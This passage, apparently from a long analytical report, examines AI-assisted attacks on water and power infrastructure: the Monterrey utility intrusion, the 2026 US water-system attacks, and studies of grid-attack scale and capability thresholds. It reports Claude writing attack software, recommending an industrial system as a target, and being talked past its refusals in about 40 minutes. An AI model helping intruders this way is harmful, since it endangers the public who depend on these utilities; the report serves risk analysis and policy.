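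This is much better evidence of how an attacker used AI than anything the police have released about the plots. Investigators could compare what the attacker asked for with what the model did and whether it worked. But the material came from the attacker, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* does not mention any inspection of the utility's equipment, so the finding that the attacker never reached the controls rests on the lack of any sign of success in those files. That finding is probably right, because the attacker relied on Claude for most of the work and would probably have kept using it after getting in. Instead, the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

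Both investigators sell security services and benefit when organisations worry about attacks like this one. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Dragos advises utilities to monitor their industrial networks, and it sells a product for doing so. However, Dragos also says, with no obvious benefit to its sales, that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger of AI attacking infrastructure by itself.

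Gambit's account has some outside support. A third security company found a server the attacker had left exposed, and Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* reports that the server's contents matched the published details "precisely". The contents showed break-ins at six Mexican government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. Trend Micro also sells security products, but it had its own evidence.

### Entering an office network and affecting the water

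To affect the water, someone who has entered a utility's office network must also get into the operational technology and change how equipment runs, and staff must fail to correct the change in time. The Monterrey attacker got only part of the way:

| Stage | Result in Monterrey |
|---|---|
| Entering the office network | Succeeded |
| Recognising a system connected to the industrial side | Claude did this |
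| Getting into the operational technology | Tried and failed |
| Changing how equipment runs | Not reached |
| Affecting customers' water | No effect recorded |

Suppose an intruder in the office network has an even chance of getting into the controls, then an even chance of changing something important, and then an even chance that staff don't correct it in time. One office intrusion in eight would then affect the water supply. The real odds are unknown, but counting every office intrusion as an attack on the water supply would greatly overstate the danger.

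An intrusion into an office network can still interrupt a service. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for several days after criminals locked files on its office network, although there was no evidence that they had reached the controls. No such interruption is known to have happened in Monterrey. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that the later campaign against US water systems did affect operations, and that some utilities issued boil-water notices or switched to manual control.

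Nobody appears to have published what the intrusion cost the Monterrey utility. Gambit's chief strategy officer expected recovery from the whole campaign to take "weeks to months", according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

### What Claude and OpenAI's models did

Dragos found that Claude did most of the technical work. It helped plan the intrusion, wrote attack software and revised it when something failed. The attacker used OpenAI's models mainly to analyse the stolen data and write reports about it in Spanish.

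A person directed the AI throughout. Check Point Research reports that, across the whole campaign, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts and the AI carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about 32 prompts per session and five commands per prompt. Trend Micro found that the attacker used the AI as an assistant, interrupting and correcting it when it went off course.

Gambit estimated that Claude generated and carried out about 75 per cent of the hacking activity on victims' systems. This figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much Claude added to what the attacker could do, because an attacker without Claude might have done the same work by hand, used ready-made software or skipped some of it.

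Dragos says the AI did in hours software development that would traditionally have taken days or weeks. Like GAO's claim about "weeks or months", this compares a real attack with an estimate. Dragos investigates intrusions, so its estimate deserves some weight. But Claude built on techniques that were already public, so its advantage would be smaller over ready-made hacking tools than over starting from nothing.

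Dragos was most worried by Claude's role in choosing the target. The attacker had asked Claude to survey the utility's internal network, without mentioning industrial systems. According to SecurityWeek, Claude identified a system connected to the industrial side as important to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. It then researched the system and helped with the attempt to get in.

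The attacker had already broken in and asked Claude broadly what was there, and Claude identified the industrial controls. Saying it did this "without being asked" can overstate its independence, since Claude did not decide by itself to attack a water utility. But the attacker, who had been looking for data, then tried to get into the controls, and might never have noticed them without Claude.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

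Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. It also said it uses examples of misuse to improve Claude, and that a newer model had more ways to disrupt misuse. If Anthropic acted only after hearing from Gambit, which recovered the records in late February, the bans came too late to protect the utility.

According to Live Science, Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate and refused some requests throughout the campaign, but the attacker got past its safeguards in about 40 minutes. As in GAO's test, the refusals delayed a persistent user but did not stop them.

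OpenAI's response changed between February and May. At first it said that it had identified attempts to misuse its models, that the models had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. After Dragos published its report, OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had carried out the campaign with "non-OpenAI models" but used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the victims' systems. OpenAI called that kind of analysis "inherently dual use".

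Both statements could be true if OpenAI's models refused to help with the hacking but agreed to summarise documents. But according to Claims Journal, Gambit said the attacker also asked ChatGPT for help with the intrusion when Claude ran into problems, and received it.

OpenAI is right that summarising documents is usually harmless, and a model may be unable to detect that they were stolen. But the attacker produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers, and a provider might notice activity on that unusual scale even if no single request looked suspicious.

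### Who the attacker was

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and the police do not appear to have arrested anyone. Gambit doesn't believe a foreign government was involved, and Dragos found no link to any group it already tracked. The attacker consistently used Spanish, which does little to narrow the search. Mexican officials said in December 2025 that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it is unclear whether those breaches were part of the same campaign.

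Accounts differ on how many people took part and why. Check Point Research describes a single operator who wanted money. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helped amateur hackers break into government servers in Mexico* describes at most five amateur "hacktivists" (people who hack for a cause). Trend Micro says only that the attacker was a Spanish-speaking "individual or group". Gambit found that the attacker wanted as many government employees' identities as possible, but did not find out what the attacker did with them.

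How much the AI helped depends heavily on the attacker's general hacking skill, which is also unknown. A competent hacker would have gained mostly speed and some knowledge of industrial systems, while a beginner might not have been able to carry out the campaign without AI.

There is some evidence that the attacker had technical skill. Gambit found that the attacker hacked into several of the victims manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The attacker could also tell when Claude was going wrong, which a complete beginner might not have been able to do.

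The main evidence that the attacker was inexperienced is their carelessness in leaving records of the campaign where researchers could find them. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, saw similar carelessness in a campaign that continued into June 2026 and included water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador among its targets. It concluded that those attackers showed "a fundamental lack of operational maturity". Unit 42 appears to connect this campaign with Gambit's case, but it has not shown that the same people were responsible. Carelessness is also weak evidence about skill, as the Moore County attack showed.

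The Monterrey attacker may not have been low-resource. By Check Point Research's dates, the campaign lasted about seven weeks, which fits the second level of RAND's scale better than the amateur level. The attacker's budget is unknown.

### Whether AI replaced industrial expertise

The evidence that the attacker lacked knowledge of industrial systems is stronger. The attacker had not previously aimed to reach such systems and did not ask Claude to look for them. Dragos found no sign that the attacker understood them, and concludes on its report page that the attacker had "no meaningful OT knowledge" and that the AI provided that knowledge.

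WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security warnings, is more careful, saying in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that the attacker had "no demonstrated OT expertise". The records contain what the attacker typed, which may not be everything the attacker knew. An engineer who only wanted government identities would have had little reason to discuss pumps. Dragos is still probably right, because few people who steal data for a living have worked in a water plant.

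Ari Ben Am, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, went further, telling Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". The Monterrey case doesn't support such a broad claim. Claude did supply expertise that the attacker seems to have lacked, by recognising an industrial system and learning about it from public documents. But disrupting a water supply also requires understanding how that particular utility works, and the attacker never got far enough to need this. The case therefore doesn't show whether Claude could have supplied that knowledge.

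Claude's knowledge also did not get the attacker past the utility's defences. Trend Micro saw the same attacker fail against other organisations, despite the AI's help, because they were well secured. It writes that AI agents can speed up attacks but "cannot conjure vulnerabilities". The failure at this utility is not much reassurance, though, because other utilities may have weaker defences and later models may be more capable.

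Dragos judged in May 2026 that current models did not give attackers new industrial capabilities, but that judgement may already be out of date. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), published in September, describes tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Controlled tests and benchmarks can measure such abilities more directly than a single intrusion can.

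AI may also increase the number of attempts. Dragos points out that far more hackers attack office networks than industrial systems, and argues that AI will lead some of those hackers to industrial targets. For illustration, if hackers got into the office networks of 1,000 utilities a year and went on to try the controls at 2 per cent of them, there would be 20 attempts. If AI raised that share to 10 per cent, there would be 100. If 5 per cent of attempts succeeded in both cases, the number of utilities whose controls were breached would rise from one a year to five.

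Harm would probably rise by less than that. The original 20 were looking for industrial systems and may have meant to disrupt them, while many of the extra 80 would be thieves who tried the controls because an AI suggested it. The Monterrey attacker gave up after the attempt failed and went back to stealing data. If one in ten of the extra intruders who got in wanted to do damage, the expected number of deliberately harmful breaches would rise from 1 to 1.4 a year. Some of the others might demand money to leave, or damage equipment by accident without understanding what they or the AI were changing.

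## The 2026 hacks of water systems in the United States

In July 2026 attackers reached the equipment that moves water at dozens of American utilities, which the attacker in Monterrey never managed to do. In a few places pressure fell or residents briefly had to boil their water. US intelligence agencies suspect Iran. In August federal agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers. The agencies did not connect this warning to the July attacks, though news reports often covered the two together.

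### The campaign

War between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. By March, a group linked to Iran was disrupting industrial controllers at American water utilities, energy companies and local governments, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning from the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Some victims lost money or had their operations disrupted. The agencies published the warning on 7 April and expanded it on 22 July to cover more makes of controller.

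Four days later, on 26 and 27 July, attackers targeted the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to Water Technology's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, staff found on Monday morning that a pump at the treatment plant had stopped. They restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes while residents drew on the water tower, the mayor said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The larger city of Plymouth temporarily lost several controllers, but its water supply was unaffected.

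By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks to the FBI. In early August the number of states rose to at least 12, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Later that month CISA gave the first national count, reporting malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

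People made this figure sound more alarming as they repeated it. CISA counted systems that attackers had targeted, whether or not they got in. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that more than 100 facilities had been "hit". By "systems", CISA may also have meant pieces of equipment, in which case one utility could be counted several times.

A tally of publicly reported attacks is much smaller. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, listed attacks in nine states, and its figures add up to 55. Minnesota had 36 of them, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). The journal's staff suspect that the attackers singled out Minnesota because of its prominence in that year's elections. The mayor of Braham, Minnesota, thought the attackers were looking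 for vulnerable technology in any town. Minnesota's officials may also have been quicker than others to find and disclose attacks.

### What happened to the water

CSIS rated every attack but one as low or medium-low in severity. The exception was in Clayton County, Georgia, where attackers locked operators out and shut down a pump station. Water pressure dropped, and the utility told customers to boil their water. It restored service within hours, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*. The utility serves about 300,000 people, but it is unclear how many of them the drop in pressure affected.

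When water pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities tell people to boil water until they have checked it. A boil-water notice therefore doesn't mean that anyone has contaminated the water. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) also mentions flooding, but doesn't give a place or amount. There appear to be no reports of illness, and nobody seems to have published a total cost.

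CISA (2026) wrote on 30 July that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, but in August it said none had caused significant disruption. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, called the attacks "pretty significant" because he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). The campaign reached an unusual number of places but did little harm in each. By comparison, customers in Moore County were without power for up to five days.

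Utility staff deserve some of the credit, because they quickly switched to manual control and stored water. The attackers may also have held back. Small Wars Journal describes two possibilities, that Iran was sending a warning without using its full abilities or that this was close to the best it could do. Evidence from earlier in the year slightly favours the first, because the Iran-linked group had made changes at some victims that could have let equipment become unsafe without warning the operators. The July attacks may therefore understate what attackers could do with this kind of access.

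### Attribution

The federal agencies formally blamed an Iranian-affiliated group for the activity that began in March, but have not done so for the July attacks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026), intelligence agencies are confident that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was responsible for the July attacks, but are still debating which group within it carried them out. One source thought officials might also be reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had said he did not think Iran was responsible and had blamed Minnesota's governor.

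On 12 August McLaughlin reported that no Iranian group had claimed the attacks. In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, senior fellow Nikita Shah writes that CyberAv3ngers, a group the US government links to the Revolutionary Guards, has since claimed them. The claim is weak evidence against Iran, because such groups want publicity and, as Shah notes, may exaggerate what they did. The choice of targets is better evidence, since the same group had attacked similar equipment before.

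Shah also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks. The war had damaged the country's communications and scattered its chain of command, so mid-ranking operators may have acted on their own.

Nobody appears to have been charged over the July attacks. On 24 August the US Treasury sanctioned at least six men accused of hacking for Iran. Prosecutors had indicted four of them the week before. But the men allegedly worked for a different body, the Ministry of Intelligence and Security, and the indictment was about breaches of email accounts, according to The Record's *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*.

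### The August warning about AI-generated scripts

On 19 August the NSA, the FBI, CISA and other agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. The targets included energy, water, chemical and food companies (NSA, 2026). The agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such working tools (quoted in The Record, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

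The warning described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later attacks. The activity mainly involved testing and caused no confirmed destruction, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. The warning is therefore good evidence that hackers use AI to prepare attacks on industrial equipment, but it gives no example of AI causing a disruption.

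The agencies did not name the hackers, and the NSA's announcement does not mention the July attacks. Another reason to treat the two separately is that the August warning was about one make of controller, while the FBI said on 30 July that it had seen the water attackers' behaviour only on another. Neither the FBI's notice nor CISA's alert of the same day mentions AI.

A connection is still possible. Before the July attacks, the agencies had seen the Iran-linked group target several makes of equipment, including the one in the August warning, and they described the August activity as part of a wider threat. This evidence supports only a suspicion, but some commentators treated it as more. The Center for AI Safety put the August warning under a heading that said Iranian hackers were "suspected of using AI", though it acknowledged that the agencies had blamed nobody. Scripts or chat records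 recovered from the July attacks, like those Gambit Security found in the Mexican case, could settle the question, but none have become public.

### The British power plant

On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The British government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said there had been no risk to the wider energy system, according to The Irish Times (2026). It has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. Nobody lost power, as expected under the N-1 rule.

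Almost everything else comes from one newspaper, the Telegraph. Other British outlets' stories drew largely on its report, according to SecurityWeek. The National Cyber Security Centre, which handles attacks on British infrastructure, had reportedly received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. This doesn't contradict the story, because a very small plant might not be regulated. Ministers took the matter seriously enough to brief energy company chiefs on protecting their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

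*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Markus Mueller, of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, has "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. He said the type of plant and the equipment the hackers reached were still unknown. The government's statement does not mention AI, so the case adds to the evidence about Iran-linked hacking but not, for now, to the evidence about AI.

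| Activity | Reach | Effect | Who officials blame | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from November 2023 | At least 75 devices compromised | Political messages on screens; some disruption | Group linked to the Revolutionary Guards | None |
| Attacks from March 2026 | Several sectors | Some disruption and financial loss | Iranian-affiliated group | None |
| Water attacks, July 2026 | Over 100 systems targeted, in at least 12 states | Low pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Nobody formally; intelligence agencies suspect Iran | None confirmed |
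| Scripts in the August 2026 warning | Number not given | Reconnaissance and testing | Nobody | Yes |
| British plant, July 2026 | One small plant | Four-day shutdown, no customers cut off | Nobody formally | None confirmed |

### What AI changed since 2023

In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers began a campaign against industrial controllers in the United States that compromised at least 75 devices. The best-known victim was the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the attackers displayed an anti-Israel message on a controller but caused no major disruption. There are no reports that they used AI. They might have consulted ChatGPT, which was a year old, but the models of 2023 were far weaker at this kind of work than later ones.

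The 2026 attacks looked much like those of 2023. Shah calls the methods basic and the defences "extremely weak", and TechRadar observed that the official advice to utilities had not changed since 2023. A group that could carry out such attacks without AI in 2023 would not have needed it to repeat them in 2026.

The two counts can't show whether AI extended the attackers' reach, because the 2026 figure of "more than 100" is systems targeted in a single month, while the 2023 figure of "at least 75" is devices compromised in a whole campaign. The effects on water service seem to have been worse in 2026. AI could have contributed to that, but so could almost three years of practice and a stronger motive. In 2023 the attackers were protesting against Israel's war in Gaza, whereas in 2026 the United States was bombing Iran.

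Experts who spoke to Sabin agreed that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need to get into these systems, but had not fundamentally changed how they do it. Mueller said attackers might once have had to buy the equipment or work through technical manuals before they could do anything with it. Dana Simberkoff, of the software company AvePoint, told SecureWorld that "the vulnerabilities were already there" and that AI made them more urgent. These experts mostly work for companies that sell security products, and none gave a measurement. Their account does fit what Dragos found in the Monterrey attacker's records, where Claude recognised and researched an industrial system for someone who apparently knew nothing about it.

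The time AI saves matters most to attackers with few hours to spare. Suppose a campaign takes 300 hours of work, 200 of them spent learning about the equipment, and AI cuts the learning to 20 hours, for a new total of 120. A state-backed team of ten working full-time would finish within a week either way. Someone with ten spare hours a week would need 12 weeks instead of 30, and would be much less likely to lose interest before finishing. In this invented example, AI helps the state-backed team least, and that kind of group probably carried out the July attacks.

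AI could also make small targets worth attacking. The United States has more than 150,000 water systems, and disrupting any one of them affects few people. The Center for AI Safety cites an argument from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, that this used to protect small utilities because attacking so many of them by hand would have taken more effort than it was worth. Software that does most of the work would reduce that effort. The argument is sensible, but the 2023 campaign weakens it, because attackers were already reaching dozens of small sites when AI tools were much worse.

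Some evidence suggests that AI has increased the number of attacks elsewhere. In the same newsletter, the Center for AI Safety summarises a Bloomberg report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. That figure counts attempts by professionals against many kinds of target, whether or not they succeeded.

### Whether the evidence applies to lone attackers

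The Chinese hackers' choice of tool is one reason to think AI might also help attackers with few resources. According to the Taiwanese researchers behind the Bloomberg report, the hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model that seldom refuses a request. They don't need the best model or anything that only a government could buy. Other people can also copy a script without understanding how it works. By Shah's account, the July attacks required little technical skill, so a state's resources may not have made much difference to whether they succeeded.

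The opposing argument is that lone attackers have always been held back by a lack of things other than technique, most of which a state supplies. One is a motive. Iran could use disruption at dozens of small utilities to frighten the American public during a war. A burglar might cut the power to rob a shop in the dark, but would gain nothing from low water pressure.

States can also wait longer. The July attackers used access they had gained as early as January 2025, a year and a half before the attacks, according to Shah. Few amateurs would keep a project going that long, though AI might shorten it. A hacker in Iran who works for the government also has little to fear from an American indictment, while one in Ohio could expect a visit from the FBI. But that protection depends partly on where someone lives, so a lone hacker in a country that doesn't cooperate with American police might be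 nearly as safe. Nobody has publicly identified the Monterrey attacker.

Of the terms in the formula for expected harm, the chance of success carries over best from state attackers to amateurs. It depended mainly on how badly utilities had protected their equipment, and a poorly protected controller is no harder for an amateur to reach than for a state. The number of attempts carries over worst, because we can infer almost nothing about how often individuals will try from one wartime campaign that produced more than 100 attempts in a month. The damage falls somewhere in between, since a novice might stop at locking staff out or might break something by accident.

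If basic methods were enough to attack a small utility in 2023, many moderately skilled people could already have done so, yet there are few reports of anyone doing it without a state's backing. Either such people rarely wanted to, in which case AI would add little risk, or they didn't know enough about industrial equipment to think of it, in which case AI could add a lot. The July attacks don't show which explanation is right, because the people suspected of carrying them out had both the motive and the knowledge.

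### The pilot in Texas and the dispute over standards

On 31 August the Trump administration launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that offers Texas water utilities free security and AI tools from 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos. A Texas state agency runs the pilot, with CISA and the EPA as partners. The White House had been planning it for months before the July attacks, according to *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Officials say its lessons will guide a possible expansion to other states. It is too early to judge the pilot, which is due to finish around the end of February 2027.

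Free help is useful to the many small utilities that have no security staff and little money, but a voluntary scheme reaches only those that sign up. Chris Harris, who runs the Arkansas Rural Water Association, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people don't take the danger seriously "until it happens to them". Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), call the government's efforts well intentioned but argue that they don't address the underlying causes. One of those causes is that the EPA lacks clear legal authority to impose broad security requirements on water utilities.

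In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Arkansas, where one of the utilities attacked in July 2026 is located, sued, as did Iowa, Missouri and industry groups. They argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small towns couldn't afford the cost. A federal appeals court halted the rule, and the EPA withdrew it.

Gus Serino, an industrial security consultant, thinks the rule would have removed most of the easy targets at modest expense. Indiana, Maryland and New York now require security assessments under their own laws, and the authorities know of no July attacks there. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because those three states would all have escaped about 43 per cent of the time if the campaign had struck 12 of the 50 states at random.

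The July attacks softened some of the opposition. The American Water Works Association, which had fought the 2023 rule, now wants minimum requirements. It supports a bill from Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, that would have an independent body write the standards, with the EPA overseeing that body. Two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, want to give the EPA direct authority through the Water Cyber Shield Act, the kind of law that Republicans and the industry have long resisted, according to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026).

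Their bill would also provide $600 million a year. Divided equally among 150,000 systems, that is $4,000 each, which would not pay for even one part-time specialist, so most of the money would have to go to larger utilities or to shared teams that serve many small ones. The cheapest protection may be to keep equipment off the internet. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, does this for the system that supplies its 135,000 people, and the July attacks did not affect it. This is less convenient because staff cannot check on a distant pump from home, but it works about as well whether or not the attacker has AI.

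## Studies of how much damage a grid attack could do

No recorded attack has caused a regional disaster, so researchers have tried to estimate how large a blackout attackers could cause and what they would need to do it.

### A $100 billion cyberattack

In July 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* by Matthew van der Merwe. The report considers one threat model, an AI-enabled cyberattack on the US grid that costs the economy $100 billion. It estimates that the attack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people, more than a quarter of the US population, for roughly a week.

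That works out at $1,000 per person, or about $143 for each day without power. The 2003 blackout offers a rough check on this rate. It cut off about 45 million Americans, most of them for no more than a day or two, and a US-Canadian task force estimated that it cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. At $143 a day, one day without power for 45 million people would cost about $6.4 billion, which is within that range. A week might not cost seven times as much as a day, though. Businesses can make up some lost work, but backup generators run out of fuel.

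GovAI calculates that this blackout would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The best-documented attack took place in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. The table below compares outages by multiplying the number cut off by the length of the outage. For the three attacks, it uses the longest time anyone was without power, so the true totals were lower.

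| Event | Cut off | Days without power | Total days | How many times larger the $100 billion blackout would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cyberattack, 2015 | 225,000 customers | 0.25 | 56,000 | 12,000 |
| Moore County, 2022 | 45,000 customers | 5 | 225,000 | 3,000 |
| Berlin, January 2026 | 100,000 people | 4 | 400,000 | 1,750 |
| North American blackout, 2003 (no attack) | 55 million people | 1 (assumed average) | 55 million | 13 |
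| $100 billion scenario | 100 million people | 7 | 700 million | 1 |

A customer is often a household of two or three people, so the first two ratios are somewhat too high. Even so, the people who attacked the Moore County substations and the Berlin power lines probably caused more disruption than the state-backed hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid. Small groups have so far done more damage to grids with physical attacks than with cyberattacks.

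A more recent cyberattack may have been larger than the one in Ukraine. Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, during the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, and Georgia Tech attributes the blackout to a cyber operation rather than bombs. Even if that is right and all of the city's roughly three million people lost power for a full day, GovAI's scenario would be more than 200 times larger. A superpower's armed forces carried out that operation, so it is weak evidence of what a small group could do. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that hackers had not caused a large-scale breach of the US grid by March 2026.

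Estimates of what a very large blackout would cost vary widely, even for blackouts of similar size. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which a cyberattack cut off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., almost as many people as in GovAI's scenario. Insurance Journal reports that losses could reach a trillion dollars, ten times GovAI's figure. Longer outages and a broader count of lost business could explain much of the difference.

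Lloyd's also gave the scenario a benchmark of one in 200. This probably reflects an insurance convention more than any evidence about attackers, since insurers commonly use a one-in-200-year loss to test whether they could stay solvent. Fortune (2015), however, describes the benchmark as an estimate of the scenario's likelihood. If it were a yearly probability, the expected harm from a $100 billion attack would be $500 million a year.

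### Why coordination is the main obstacle

GovAI found no single, very difficult technical step that a catastrophic attack depends on. If there were one, an AI developer could test whether its model helps with that step and add safeguards if it does. In GovAI's assessment, the main limit on attackers is their capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

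An attack with many parts that must all work is difficult for a small group. If an operation has 50 such parts, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 50 work is about one in 200. Someone who does very well in a test of one part would therefore almost always fail at the whole operation. A real attack might survive some failures, and some parts might succeed or fail together, but an attacker's skill at one site is still a poor guide to what they could do at 50.

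A larger group could do more of the work, but any recruit might be an informant or talk to one. If the chance of that were 5 per cent for each recruit, a group of 20 would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such person. Everyone who helped Skyler Philippi with the Nashville plot worked for the FBI. No identified low-resource group has damaged more than four substations in one day. Two men damaged four on Christmas Day 2022 and were arrested within a week.

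In July 2026, attackers went after more than 100 American water systems in a month, using basic methods on poorly protected equipment, and the effects stayed local. A state-backed group can evidently reach many targets, but this does not necessarily contradict GovAI. Producing one large, lasting effect from many different targets takes a wider range of skills, and nobody has shown that a small group can do it.

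Changes to the grid could make coordinating an attack harder still. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works mainly for the US government, argues in *Surfing the Wave* (2025) that solar panels, batteries and other small power sources can make the grid more resilient, because an attacker would have to disrupt many more targets to black out the country. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, saw the grid's growth in nearly the opposite way, telling McDonnell that there was "a growing surface of attack". Both could be right, because a grid with more parts gives attackers more chances to cause a small outage but makes a national one harder to cause, provided that the parts don't all fail for the same reason.

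### Why $10 billion may be a more useful threshold

AI developers and governments use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards or should not be released. A threshold is useful if a model crosses it before the harm becomes likely and crossing it gives the developer a reason to do something it would not already be doing. GovAI concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed at that one scenario.

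Its reasoning depends on who the attacker is. An AI system that let people with little skill coordinate such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, and the developer should already have acted on those risks. The most capable states may be able to carry out the attack without AI. They have held back, at least outside active conflict, largely because they fear retaliation or escalation. A better AI model doesn't remove that fear, so it is unclear how further AI help would change the risk.

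GovAI thinks a $10 billion attack looks "qualitatively easier", so a model might make one possible before it posed greater dangers elsewhere. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to cutting power to ten million people for a week, or 70 million for a day. The accidental blackout of 2003 was close to that scale.

The lower threshold could also cover more of the expected harm. A $100 billion attack does ten times the damage of a $10 billion one, so the two contribute equally to expected harm if the smaller is ten times as likely. If it is 50 times as likely, it contributes five times as much. Nobody knows how much more likely the smaller attack is, but if coordination is what limits attackers, the chance of success should fall quickly as the number of targets rises.

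One weakness of the argument is that it assumes developers would notice the greater dangers in other fields and respond to them. If their tests in those fields were poor, dropping the grid scenario would remove a useful backup. Even $10 billion is far more damage than any low-resource attacker has caused. The Berlin blackout of January 2026 cost at most $57 million at GovAI's rate, so a $10 billion attack would be at least 175 times larger. A $10 billion threshold would miss local outages, the only kind of successful attack by small groups on record. GovAI says the $100 billion scenario remains useful for understanding less damaging cyber risks.

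### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If the limit on attackers is a shortage of capable people working together, agents that do those people's work might matter far more than a chatbot that answers questions.

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that large cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts. Lone attackers don't face the secrecy rules that governments do, but they are even shorter of experts.

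Some evidence suggests that agents differ from earlier tools. Earlier, researchers at RAND found that people attempting hacking tasks got no statistically significant benefit from AI help. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the AI of April 2026 made such skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Ee, Rosen and colleagues note in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that agents have already carried out significant parts of state-sponsored campaigns by themselves. The National Academies judge in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that advances in AI will probably favour attackers over defenders in the near term.

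None of this shows that agents can coordinate a national attack. Skill at separate tasks is only part of what GovAI describes. In the best-documented AI-assisted attack on a utility, in Monterrey, a person had to keep correcting the AI, and the attack never got past the office network. It is also unclear whether agents can solve Sulmeyer's first problem, because predicting how a real grid will respond takes information that utilities keep private, and an attacker can't rehearse on the grid itself. Defenders will have agents too, and can test them on their own systems.

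If agents do loosen the constraint, it could happen quickly. In the example of an operation with 50 parts, raising the chance that each part works from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the chance that they all work from about 0.5 to 60 per cent. A developer might not be alarmed to see its model improve by a few points on individual tasks. Testing whether agents can sustain long operations with many parts, on simulated networks with active defenders, would therefore reveal more about this danger than testing single skills.

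Easier coordination would also affect states and small groups differently. Fear of retaliation restrains a government, but someone who wants society to collapse may not care about it. If AI gave such a person the capacity of a large team, GovAI's argument that willingness limits the risk would no longer apply to them. Its other argument would still apply, because a person with that much help could probably do worse things than attack the grid.

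### The National Academies on physical attacks

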